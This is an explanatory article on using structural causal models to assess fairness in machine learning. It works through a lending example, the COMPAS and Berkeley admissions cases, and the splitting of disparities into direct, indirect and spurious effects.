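# Structural causal models for fairness in machine learning and the limits of focusing on the classifier

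## What is a structural causal model, and what does it add to a test of fairness?

Banks and courts increasingly use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or whom to release before trial. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that turns a person's features into a yes-or-no prediction or a score. Research on fairness in machine learning examines whether classifiers wrongly disadvantage people because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. According to *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), most of this research takes the dataset as fixed, measures unfairness by some criterion and then corrects it by altering the classifier. Other researchers study the data-generating process, the chain of real-world causes, including measurement and sampling, that produced the data. They represent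 it with a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that specify which variables cause which. A disparity between groups may have arisen at any point in this process, rather than in the classifier.

### Three tests on one lending case

In an invented example, a bank decides whether to approve loan applications. Every applicant belongs to one of two groups, A = 0 or A = 1, where A is the protected attribute. X is the applicant's income, in units of 10,000 dollars above the lowest income in the pool. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The classifier h uses only income, and its prediction Ŷ is 1 (approve) when X is at least 3. Each group has 400 applicants, with 100 at each of four income levels. The chance of repayment is 30% when X is 0 and rises by 10 percentage points with each further unit.

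| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income levels (100 applicants at each) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Would repay | 180 of 400 (45%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Approved | 100 of 400 (25%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 60 of 180 (33%) | 210 of 260 (81%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 40 of 220 (18%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| Would repay, among those with an income of 3 | 60% | 60% |

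Demographic parity holds when the bank approves both groups at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". Here the rates are 25% and 75%, even though h never uses A. Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs does little good when another input carries much of the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) described two weaknesses of parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank could satisfy it by lending to good risks in one group and bad risks in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And where repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even a classifier that predicts perfectly who will repay.

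Their alternative was equalized odds, under which the prediction may depend on A only through the true outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1. Both groups then have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same approval rate among people who would default. The bank fails this test too, since it approves 33% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 81% in the other.

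Calibration conditions on the score S, here an estimated chance of repayment, and requires the same repayment rate in both groups at each score: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every s. If the bank scores applicants by 0.3 + 0.1X, the score is calibrated because applicants with the same income repay at the same rate in both groups. But among applicants approved by the bank's yes-or-no decision, 60% repay in group 0 and 70% in group 1, because the approved members of group 1 include people with incomes of 4 and 5. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equality between these two rates predictive parity and notes that a calibrated score can fail it.

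Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with Y = 1). The conditions are that the score matches actual frequencies within each group, that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. Chouldechova similarly showed that, for yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

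Her proof rests on one identity. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Her work was prompted by COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct on the data from Broward County, Florida. The recidivism rate there was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so with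 equal PPVs, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable.

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration each depend only on the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction, that is, on how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call such tests observational criteria. Group 0 might earn less because employers underpay its members or because its members are younger. If the joint distribution is the same in both cases, all three tests give the same results.

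### Equations and arrows

An SCM adds a mechanism for each variable. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) defines an SCM by four components: the observed variables; background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a function for each observed variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the lending case, the whole model can be written in four lines.

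| Variable | Equation | Background term |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | A := U₁ | U₁ is 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| Income | X := 2A + U₂ | U₂ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| Repayment | Y := 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.1X, otherwise 0 | U₃ is uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Prediction | Ŷ := 1 if X ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | none |

These equations generate the shares in the earlier table. U₂ stands for everything other than A that affects an applicant's income, including skill and luck, and U₃ plays the same role for repayment. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right side determines the left but not the reverse. X = 2A + U₂ can be solved for A, but a pay rise does not move a person into another group. Ordinary algebra cannot record that asymmetry. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, complains that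 only a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the fact that mud does not cause rain.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this example, the graph is A → X → Y, with a second arrow from X to Ŷ. A variable's descendants are all the variables it influences, directly or through a chain of arrows, so X, Y and Ŷ are descendants of A. Income is a mediator because it lies on a causal path from A to the outcome. A confounder correlates with A and affects the outcome but is not caused by A. Age would be a confounder if members of group 1 happened to be older and older people repaid more reliably.

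The graph shows which variables may enter each function, but not the function's form. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that its real assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow such as the one from A to X only allows for one. The lending model has no arrow from A to Y, so it assumes that group membership makes no difference to repayment once income is fixed, which a critic could well dispute. The model also assumes that the three background terms are independent of one another, so that no unobserved factor affects two variables at once.

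### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. A single SCM determines the answers at all three levels, a point that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates in the current notation. For the bank, the questions might be as follows.

The observational question is what share of applicants with an income of 3 will repay. The answer, P(Y = 1 | X = 3), is 60%, and the bank can calculate it from past records if they cover everyone.

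An example of an interventional question is what share of all applicants would repay if a subsidy brought every income to exactly 3. An intervention is a change from outside the model that replaces one or more equations and leaves the others alone. Here X := 3 replaces X := 2A + U₂, which removes the arrow from A to X. The resulting share is written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 3)) and is also 60%. The two results agree because income and repayment have no common cause in this model. Even here, conditioning and intervening give different results for other quantities. Every applicant with an income of 5 belongs to group 1, so P(A = 1 | X = 5) = 1, but a subsidy that raised every income to 5 would not change anyone's group, so P(A = 1 | do(X = 5)) is still one half.

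Repayment also behaves this way when it and income share a cause. Suppose ill health both lowers income and makes repayment harder at any given income. A high income is then partly a sign of good health, but a subsidy does not make anyone healthier. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) works through a linear model of this shape, where a variable Z influences a second variable and both influence Y. If every coefficient is 1 and the background terms are independent standard normal variables, someone who observes the second variable one unit above its average should expect Y to be 1.5 units above its own. Setting the second variable one unit higher raises Y by only 1 unit, because the other half unit comes from Z, which the intervention does not change.

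A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. For example, if the bank refuses an applicant in group 0 with an income of 1, we can ask what her income would have been had she belonged to group 1. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

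1. Infer the background term from what is known about her (abduction). Her income satisfies 1 = 2 × 0 + U₂, so U₂ = 1.
2. Change the equation (action). A := 1 replaces A := U₁.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same background term (prediction). Her income becomes X = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The bank would have approved her at an income of 3. The classifier therefore violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different.

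Often the evidence only narrows down the value of the background term. Suppose another applicant with an income of 1 borrowed elsewhere and defaulted. His default means that U₃ was at least 0.4, with every value from 0.4 to 1 equally likely. With an income of 3, he would have repaid if U₃ were below 0.6, which covers a third of that range. The counterfactual probability that he would have repaid is therefore about 33%, compared with 60% for an applicant about whom the bank knows nothing. An experiment that assigned incomes at random could establish the 60% but not the 33%, because nobody can rerun the same man's loan with a different income.

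The steps have to come in this order. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, first presented in 1995, illustrate why with a firing squad. A captain gives the signal, Bob and the other riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. We can infer from Bob's shot that the captain gave the signal. If we then change only Bob's equation so that he doesn't fire, the signal stays in place, the other riflemen still fire, and the prisoner still dies. It would be a mistake to infer from Bob's imagined failure to fire that the captain never gave the signal. Likewise, in the lending case, imagining a higher income for an applicant doesn't change her group.

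An SCM allows a test of fairness to address the second and third kinds of question. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) places demographic parity on the first rung of Pearl's ladder and counterfactual fairness on the third. Information from a higher rung can answer a question on a lower one, but not the reverse. Pearl's examples of causal questions include whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination. This fits the ordinary meaning of discrimination, since saying that someone lost a job because of her sex implies something about what would have happened if her sex had been different.

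### The classifier as one node

Kilbertus and colleagues model a predictor as a node without children, whose parents are its input variables. In the lending case that node is Ŷ, whose equation is the last line of the table. The bank wrote this equation and knows it exactly, but it can only estimate the equations for income and repayment, which describe a labour market and the finances of borrowers. A realistic graph would have many more nodes outside the predictor, such as schooling, occupation or the way the bank verifies an income.

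Loftus and colleagues propose extending the graph beyond the prediction to the parts of the system that decisions based on it will affect. For example, a refused applicant may be unable to buy the car she needs for a better job. In that case Ŷ, which previously had no children in the graph, has an arrow to next year's income.

A causal graph that includes the classifier can also include the alternatives to changing it. The bank could change its own equation, for instance by setting a separate threshold of 1 for group 0. A government or an employer could change an earlier equation to raise group 0's incomes by 2 units. Either step would bring the approval rate in both groups to 75%, but in this model only the second would raise repayment in group 0, from 45% to 65%. A lender or a public agency could also change the equations after the prediction to alter what a refusal leads to, perhaps by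 offering a smaller loan.

The method is older than its use in fairness. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams in the 1920s, and economists worked with structural equations from the 1940s. From the 1990s, Judea Pearl and his collaborators combined equations and graphs with a formal account of interventions and counterfactuals. Fairness researchers took up the method in earnest in 2017. Kusner and colleagues called their paper the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, which slightly overstates its novelty, since Kilbertus and colleagues cite earlier work that had used causal methods to discover discrimination in existing datasets. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defined discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along particular paths in the graph, and cited a paper by Zhang, Wu and Wu from the same year as its closest predecessor.

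Much of this early work still aimed at a better predictor. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) studied recourse, meaning what a rejected person can do to get a favourable decision. This led them to argue that fairness research may benefit from considering "the larger system at play" and not the classifier alone.

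## Why can data and predictions alone not show whether a system is fair?

### The Berkeley admissions case

In fall 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap too large to be due to chance. Admissions therefore failed demographic parity, and Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated whether Berkeley was discriminating against women. Because each department made its own decisions, their 1975 study compared men and women within departments, and the gap disappeared. The figures for the six largest departments, used in the University of Pennsylvania student exercise *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, show the same pattern.

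| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. But 51% of the men applied to A or B, the two easiest departments to get into, compared with only 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania solution weights each department by its total number of applicants, as if men and women had applied in the same proportions. With this weighting, the admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

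Pearl treats department choice as a mediator. Sex can affect admission directly, if committees treat women differently, and indirectly, if women apply to different departments. According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), comparing overall admission rates captures both effects, whereas comparing rates within departments captures only the direct one. Pearl argues in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that an employer sued for hiring discrimination has to prove that sex or race does not directly influence its decisions, whatever indirect effect it may have through applicants' qualifications.

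The admissions figures alone do not show that department is the variable to adjust for. In lecture slides at UCLA, Pearl asks why anyone should break the data down by department rather than by some other variable. Loftus and colleagues answer that adjusting for department makes sense only because we already understand that department choice is causally related to admission.

Equal overall rates can also mislead. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of a system that decides which teachers to fire and may be biased against those who start the year with weak classes. It fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong ones. In rich neighbourhoods, however, it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and under 7% of the others. Few teachers there have weak classes, so the difference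 does not show in the overall rates. School location is a confounder, and adjusting for it gives the effect of an intervention on class strength. The system would fire 13% of all teachers if every class were weak, and about 4% if every class were strong.

Even the comparison within departments may be wrong. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis because some unrecorded factor might influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong male applicants and 40% of weak ones, but only 60% of strong women and 20% of weak women. If half of the men who apply there are strong and all of the women are, the department admits 60% of each sex, so its overall admission rates don't show that it discriminates against women.

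Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allowed for a hidden factor of this kind and asked whether the records could still reveal a direct effect of sex. If there is no direct effect, their model implies that two shares for each department cannot add up to more than 1. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all women, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the corresponding shares who applied there and were rejected. The data for the six largest departments satisfy this inequality, but they could have arisen with or without a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data. The test had little chance of detecting a direct effect here, because the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the men or more than half of the women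 apply to one department, and none of the six drew more than a third of either sex.

### Resolving variables

Bickel and his co-authors thought that society had "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues point out that, even if the committees treated men and women alike, one can therefore judge the outcome unfair because of what influenced the choice of department. Applicants had some say in where they applied, but they did not choose the gender norms they grew up with.

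Kilbertus and colleagues make this judgement an explicit part of the analysis. They call a variable resolving if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Any other variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) leads from A to it without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only a direct arrow from sex to admission would count as unresolved discrimination at Berkeley. If it is not, the path through department also counts, and admissions exhibit unresolved discrimination even if every committee ignores sex. Likewise, the bank's income-only classifier is free of unresolved discrimination only if income is resolving.

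Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint, because it treats every path from A as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Their notion of proxy discrimination presumes the opposite, that a path is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy for A, such as a name. The definition of unresolved discrimination gives a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the true outcome Y is the only one. Both causal versions differ from the observational criteria. For example, if A and the prediction are correlated only because they share a cause, demographic parity fails, but there is no unresolved discrimination because no directed path links A to the prediction.

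Observational tests can partly account for the same judgement. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends comparing groups within each level of a mediator, as in the Berkeley study, when one regards the mediator as legitimate. But this comparison isolates the direct path only if the causal graph is right.

### One dataset, two causal graphs

Even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, the joint distribution may not show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no observational criterion can determine this in general, even for the most accurate predictor possible. The proof uses two causal graphs that generate exactly the same data, though only one contains unresolved discrimination. Both graphs come from Hardt and colleagues, who used them to show a limitation of their own criterion, equalized odds.

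In a lending version, A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and Y is +1 for people who would repay and −1 for those who would default. The dataset also has columns X₁ and X₂. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, and every normal distribution below has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Income graph | Record graph |
|---|---|---|
| Main chain | A → X₁ → Y | A → Y → X₂ |
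| First step | X₁ (income) is normal around A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise around A − 1 | Y is +1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |
| Second step | Y is +1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | X₂ (financial record) is normal around Y |
| Third step | X₂ := X₁ − A | X₁ := A + X₂ |
| Most accurate score | X₁ | A + X₂ |

In the income graph, group membership (A) affects income (X₁), and income alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is the applicant's income. If income is a resolving variable, this score contains no unresolved discrimination, because the only path from group membership to the score runs through income.

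In the record graph, group membership (A) affects repayment (Y) through factors missing from the dataset, and the applicant's financial record (X₂) is a noisy sign of whether they will repay. The most accurate lender therefore uses group membership as well as the record. It adds 1 to the scores of people in group +1 and subtracts 1 from the scores of people in group −1, which Hardt and colleagues liken to profiling. A influences this score both directly and through Y and X₂. Neither path passes through X₁, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

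Two applicants, one from each group, both have X₁ = 0.5. Both have a 73% chance of repaying, and the lender gives them the same score. In the income graph, they have the same income. In the record graph, the applicant from group −1 has a financial record of 1.5 and the one from group +1 has a record of −0.5, so the applicant from group −1 needs a much better record to get the same score.

The two graphs nevertheless produce identical data. In the record graph, the odds of repayment before anyone looks at the record are e²ᴬ to 1, so 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay. By Bayes' rule, a record of X₂ multiplies these odds by e raised to the power 2X₂. The probability of repayment is then σ(2(A + X₂)), or σ(2X₁), exactly as in the income graph. Since X₁ equals A + X₂, it is normal around A + 1 for repayers, who make up a share σ(2A) of the group, and around A − 1 for defaulters. This is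 the same distribution that the first equation of the income graph gives X₁. X₂ equals X₁ − A in both graphs, so all four columns have the same joint distribution.

Any test based on these columns must therefore give the same result for both lenders. Their scores are equally well calibrated, and both fail equalized odds. An auditor could tell the lenders apart by finding out that X₁ is income at one and a sum of record and group membership at the other. But the joint distribution does not contain this information about how the column was produced.

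The same problem arises with equalized odds, where the best score that satisfies the criterion is X₂ in both graphs. In the record graph, X₂ is the financial record, but in the income graph it is income minus 1 for group +1 and income plus 1 for group −1. Hardt and colleagues call this adjustment "corrective discrimination". If repayment is the only resolving variable, X₂ exhibits unresolved discrimination in the income graph but not in the record graph.

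### How special is the example?

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, meaning the same cases where one variable doesn't help predict another once we know certain others. The income and record graphs are not Markov equivalent. In the income graph, A doesn't help predict Y once we know X₁. The record graph has an arrow from A to Y, so for most parameter values A would still help predict Y among people with the same X₁. If the financial record had a standard deviation of 2 and everything else stayed the same, an auditor could detect that A still helps predict Y and rule out the income graph.

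The example therefore violates faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Researchers who try to infer causal graphs from data often assume faithfulness because exact cancellation would be unlikely in nature. Under this assumption, data can narrow the possibilities to a set of Markov equivalent graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can then be used to detect unresolved discrimination under certain conditions.

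They reply that cancellation in a designed predictor is not a coincidence. For example, an engineer who wants to remove the influence of a proxy sets one coefficient to offset another. The reply is convincing for these two graphs because X₁ and X₂ are themselves optimal scores. With the noisier financial record, the most accurate score would be 4A + X₂ instead of A + X₂. If the lender stored this new score as X₁, A would again add no information about Y once we knew X₁. We could then draw a new income graph that produced the same data. Such cancellations are less likely in a dataset of natural measurements than in one that includes an optimised score.

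Bhadane and colleagues give a starker example of unfaithfulness, which works even without a hidden factor. In a simplified version, a department tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. It admits half of each sex, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. Even an experiment that randomized the sex stated on application forms would show no difference in admission rates. The example is unrealistic, but it shows that equal admission rates within a department cannot rule out a direct effect of sex. If the rates differ and the graph has no hidden factors, however, sex must affect the decision directly.

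### The case for observational criteria

Observational criteria need much less information. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 using only each person's race, score and whether they later defaulted. Although the scoring formula was proprietary, they could work out which thresholds a lender would choose under various fairness rules and how each rule would affect the groups. Their method for correcting a classifier also needs no access to its features or training process. A regulator could require a bank to report its error rates by group, and anyone with the same records could check the figures.

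A causal audit needs a graph, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on being able to construct a valid one. Makhlouf and colleagues note that some causal quantities are not identifiable even with the right graph, meaning that two models with the same graph can fit the data equally well but give different answers. Loftus and colleagues point out that counterfactuals about individuals, which even experiments cannot settle, need further assumptions about the equations. Two auditors with different graphs might therefore disagree about the same bank, and the bank's records might not show which was right.

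This is an advantage of observational criteria, but it helps more with measuring a disparity than with judging it. Anyone can verify Berkeley's nine-point gap. Calling it unfair, or dismissing it because it vanishes within departments, requires assumptions about why applicants chose their departments and what else affected admission. Loftus and colleagues argue that analysts who adjust for a variable often make such causal assumptions without stating them, and that a causal model at least opens the assumptions to criticism.

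Berkeley's admissions failed demographic parity, which was reason enough to investigate without a causal graph. But the right remedy depends on what caused the gap. New rules for admissions committees would help if the committees were treating women unfairly, but would do little if the gap began with the advice girls received at school.

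## How does a causal model split a disparity into its sources?

A gap between two groups can have several causes, and anyone choosing a remedy needs to know how much each contributed. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides the gap into three parts: a direct effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect from confounders.

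Sewall Wright's path analysis could already separate effects in linear models, and Pearl later defined direct and indirect effects for equations of any form. Neither effect covers differences caused by confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate this with an invented company that a rejected applicant sues for religious discrimination. The company hires only people with higher education, and in this society education makes people less religious, so the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ as much as possible. The gap is entirely spurious, because education affects both religion and hiring. An expert witness tries six established causal measures, and all of them equal zero because neither religion nor anything it influences affects hiring.

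### The standard fairness model

To calculate the three parts, an analyst first sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. In the graph, called the standard fairness model, arrows run from A and Z to both W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed double-headed arrow between A and Z means that they are associated for some reason outside the model. For the COMPAS risk tool, Plečko and Bareinboim take race as A, put age and gender in Z, and put juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W.

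The analyst doesn't have to work out whether juvenile offences lead to later ones, or how any other variables within a group affect each other. But the model assumes that no unobserved factor affects two of the groups, apart from whatever links A and Z.

This makes the model easy to set up but hard to refute. Zhang and Bareinboim note that it can fit any joint distribution of the four groups of variables. Analysts therefore cannot tell from the data whether a variable is in the wrong group.

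### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an employer pays group 1 more than group 0. Y is hourly pay in dollars above the minimum wage, W is years of training compared with the average in group 0, and Z is age in decades. The average age is 30 in group 0 and 35 in group 1, so the average of Z differs by 0.5. The equations are

W := 2A + noise

Y := A + 0.5W + Z + noise

with both noise terms averaging zero. The employer pays members of group 1 an extra dollar because of their group, and pays everyone 50 cents for each year of training and a dollar for each decade of age. We can get from group 0's average pay to group 1's in three steps.

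| Whose pay | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | $3.00 | |
| The same people, paid as members of group 1 but with their own training | $4.00 | Direct: $1.00 |
| The same people, also with the training they would have had in group 1 | $5.00 | Indirect: $1.00 |
| Group 1 as it is | $5.50 | Spurious: $0.50 |

Write Y(1) for the pay a person would get if A were 1, and Y(1, W(0)) for their pay if A were 1 in the pay equation but their training stayed as it would be with A = 0. With E for an average, the three parts are:

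- direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0]
- indirect effect = E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]
- spurious effect = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the gap, here $2.50. For a yes-or-no outcome, the averages are probabilities.

The signs depend on the direction in which each effect is measured. All the differences above run from group 0 to group 1. Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction and therefore subtract them, which gives gap = DE − IE − SE, or 1 − (−1) − (−0.5) = 2.5. Zhang and Bareinboim use group 1 for the disadvantaged group and reverse the direct effect instead. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains their formula as the spurious disparity, plus the advantage the group lost through indirect discrimination, minus the advantage it would have gained without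 direct discrimination.

It is easy to make mistakes when splitting a disparity into its sources. In 2018 census data on US government employees, Plečko and Bareinboim find that men earn $14,000 a year more than women. They report a direct effect of $9,980, an indirect effect of $5,126 and a spurious effect of −$1,675. Under their formula, these effects total $16,781. With the opposite sign on the spurious effect, the total would be $13,431, which is much closer to $14,000, so they probably reversed a sign.

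Each part of the invented pay gap needs a different remedy. The employer can remove the dollar due to the direct effect by ignoring group membership when it sets pay. To address the dollar due to the indirect effect, it could provide equal access to training, or stop basing pay on training if training doesn't make people better at the job. These changes wouldn't affect the 50 cents due to age. For that part, the employer could stop rewarding age, or find out why its older workers come mostly from group 1.

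### Two analyses of the Adult census data

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard fairness model to a revised version of the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records that fairness researchers often use. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and women were about 19 percentage points less likely than men to do so.

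Their first analysis treats education as the only confounder and weekly working hours, in 20-hour bands, as the only mediator. To estimate the direct effect, they compare women and men with the same education and hours. They then average the differences, weighting each band of hours by its share among men with that education. The direct effect is about 16 points, which leaves about 3 points for hours and education together.

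This result assumes that gender does not influence education and that no hidden factor, such as health, affects both hours and income. The analysis also leaves out occupation. If a woman earns less than a man with the same education and hours because she is a nurse and he is an engineer, the analysis counts the difference as a direct effect of gender.

Berarducci and colleagues ran a second analysis on the same dataset, with native country and "relationship" (a person's position in the household) as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. This time 97% of the gap was spurious, nearly all of it because of relationship, and the direct effect was half a point in women's favour. They speculate that the disparity is mainly an artefact of confounding by relationship.

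That reading is hard to accept. A confounder must not be an effect of A, but relationship depends partly on sex, since its categories in the original Adult data include "husband" and "wife". The data therefore contain almost no women in the "husband" category to compare with the men. The software handles empty categories by adding one imaginary case of each outcome, which sets the chance of a low income at 50% when there are no real cases. This may largely explain the near-zero direct effect. The smoothing probably also explains why the total gap fell from 19 points to 17, since adding variables should not change it. The first analysis is more believable than the second, but only because of what we know about households and jobs.

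### Oxygen readings in intensive care

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen level in a patient's blood, and it tends to read too high for patients with dark skin. Doctors who rely on it may therefore underestimate how much oxygen these patients need. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this affects the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine helps a patient breathe through a tube. It compares Black and White patients using records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions to hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 to one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV).

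Their confounders are age, gender and scores for the patient's health before intensive care. They divide the mediators into two groups. V contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from an arterial blood test, and the difference between the two. W contains other measurements after admission, such as laboratory results and temperature. With A = 1 for Black patients, the effect they estimate is

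E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))].

The first term is the average outcome if every patient were Black. The second term is the same average, but with only the oxygen variables changed to what they would be for White patients with the same other measurements.

| Effect through the oxygen variables | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
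| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The effect on whether doctors ventilate Black patients is very small, but the effect on how long ventilation lasts is larger, especially in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may use other information when deciding whether to start ventilation.

The 7.4 hours do not measure the harm done by faulty readings, because V includes the patient's true oxygen level. A real difference in oxygen between Black and White patients would contribute even if every oximeter were perfect. The estimate also assumes that V and W have no hidden common cause. For example, an undiagnosed lung disease could lower a patient's oxygen and change their breathing rate, which belongs to W. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not identify the effect in that case. They also show that ignoring W, as an earlier study of oxygen treatment did,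 can reverse the direction of the estimated disparity.

### Which parts are unfair?

The decomposition gives the size of each part but does not show which parts are unfair. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a predictor as unfair if any of the three effects is non-zero. This criterion is too strict if some paths are acceptable. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that the indirect effect does not separate fair paths from unfair ones. An analyst has to decide beforehand which paths are fair, as with resolving variables.

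Researchers also disagree about the spurious part. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), causal definitions of fairness permit paths through confounders, because these paths are not effects of race. Zhang and Bareinboim count them as a form of indirect discrimination. Their example is redlining, in which banks or insurers deny services to residents of certain areas, and areas differ in racial composition. If location is a confounder, redlining would pass a test that measures only the effects of race, so it seems worth examining the spurious part too.

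A total disparity of zero can still have unfair components. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a firm that hires accountants on the basis of a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but the female candidates are younger on average. An indirect effect of 14 percentage points in women's favour cancels a spurious effect of 14 points against them. They think this might be acceptable if women leave the profession early by choice but could be unfair if adverse conditions push them out, although the equations are the same in both cases.

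American law draws a related distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice has worse results for a protected group. An employer may defend such a practice as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with the direct effect and disparate impact with the indirect and spurious effects. Their procedure first tests whether the direct effect is zero. It then tests the indirect effect, unless the user has declared the mediators a business necessity, and the spurious effect, unless the user has declared the confounders a business necessity. In a later version of their work, they describe a spectrum that runs from requiring the protected attribute to have no direct effect to requiring it to have no effect at all, with business necessity determining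 the right point between them.

The user's choice of which paths to allow can be controversial. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) illustrate this choice with a tool that predicts reoffending. They disallow the direct paths from race and age to the prediction but allow the paths through prior offences. A critic might object to allowing the latter because a person's record depends partly on where the police patrol.

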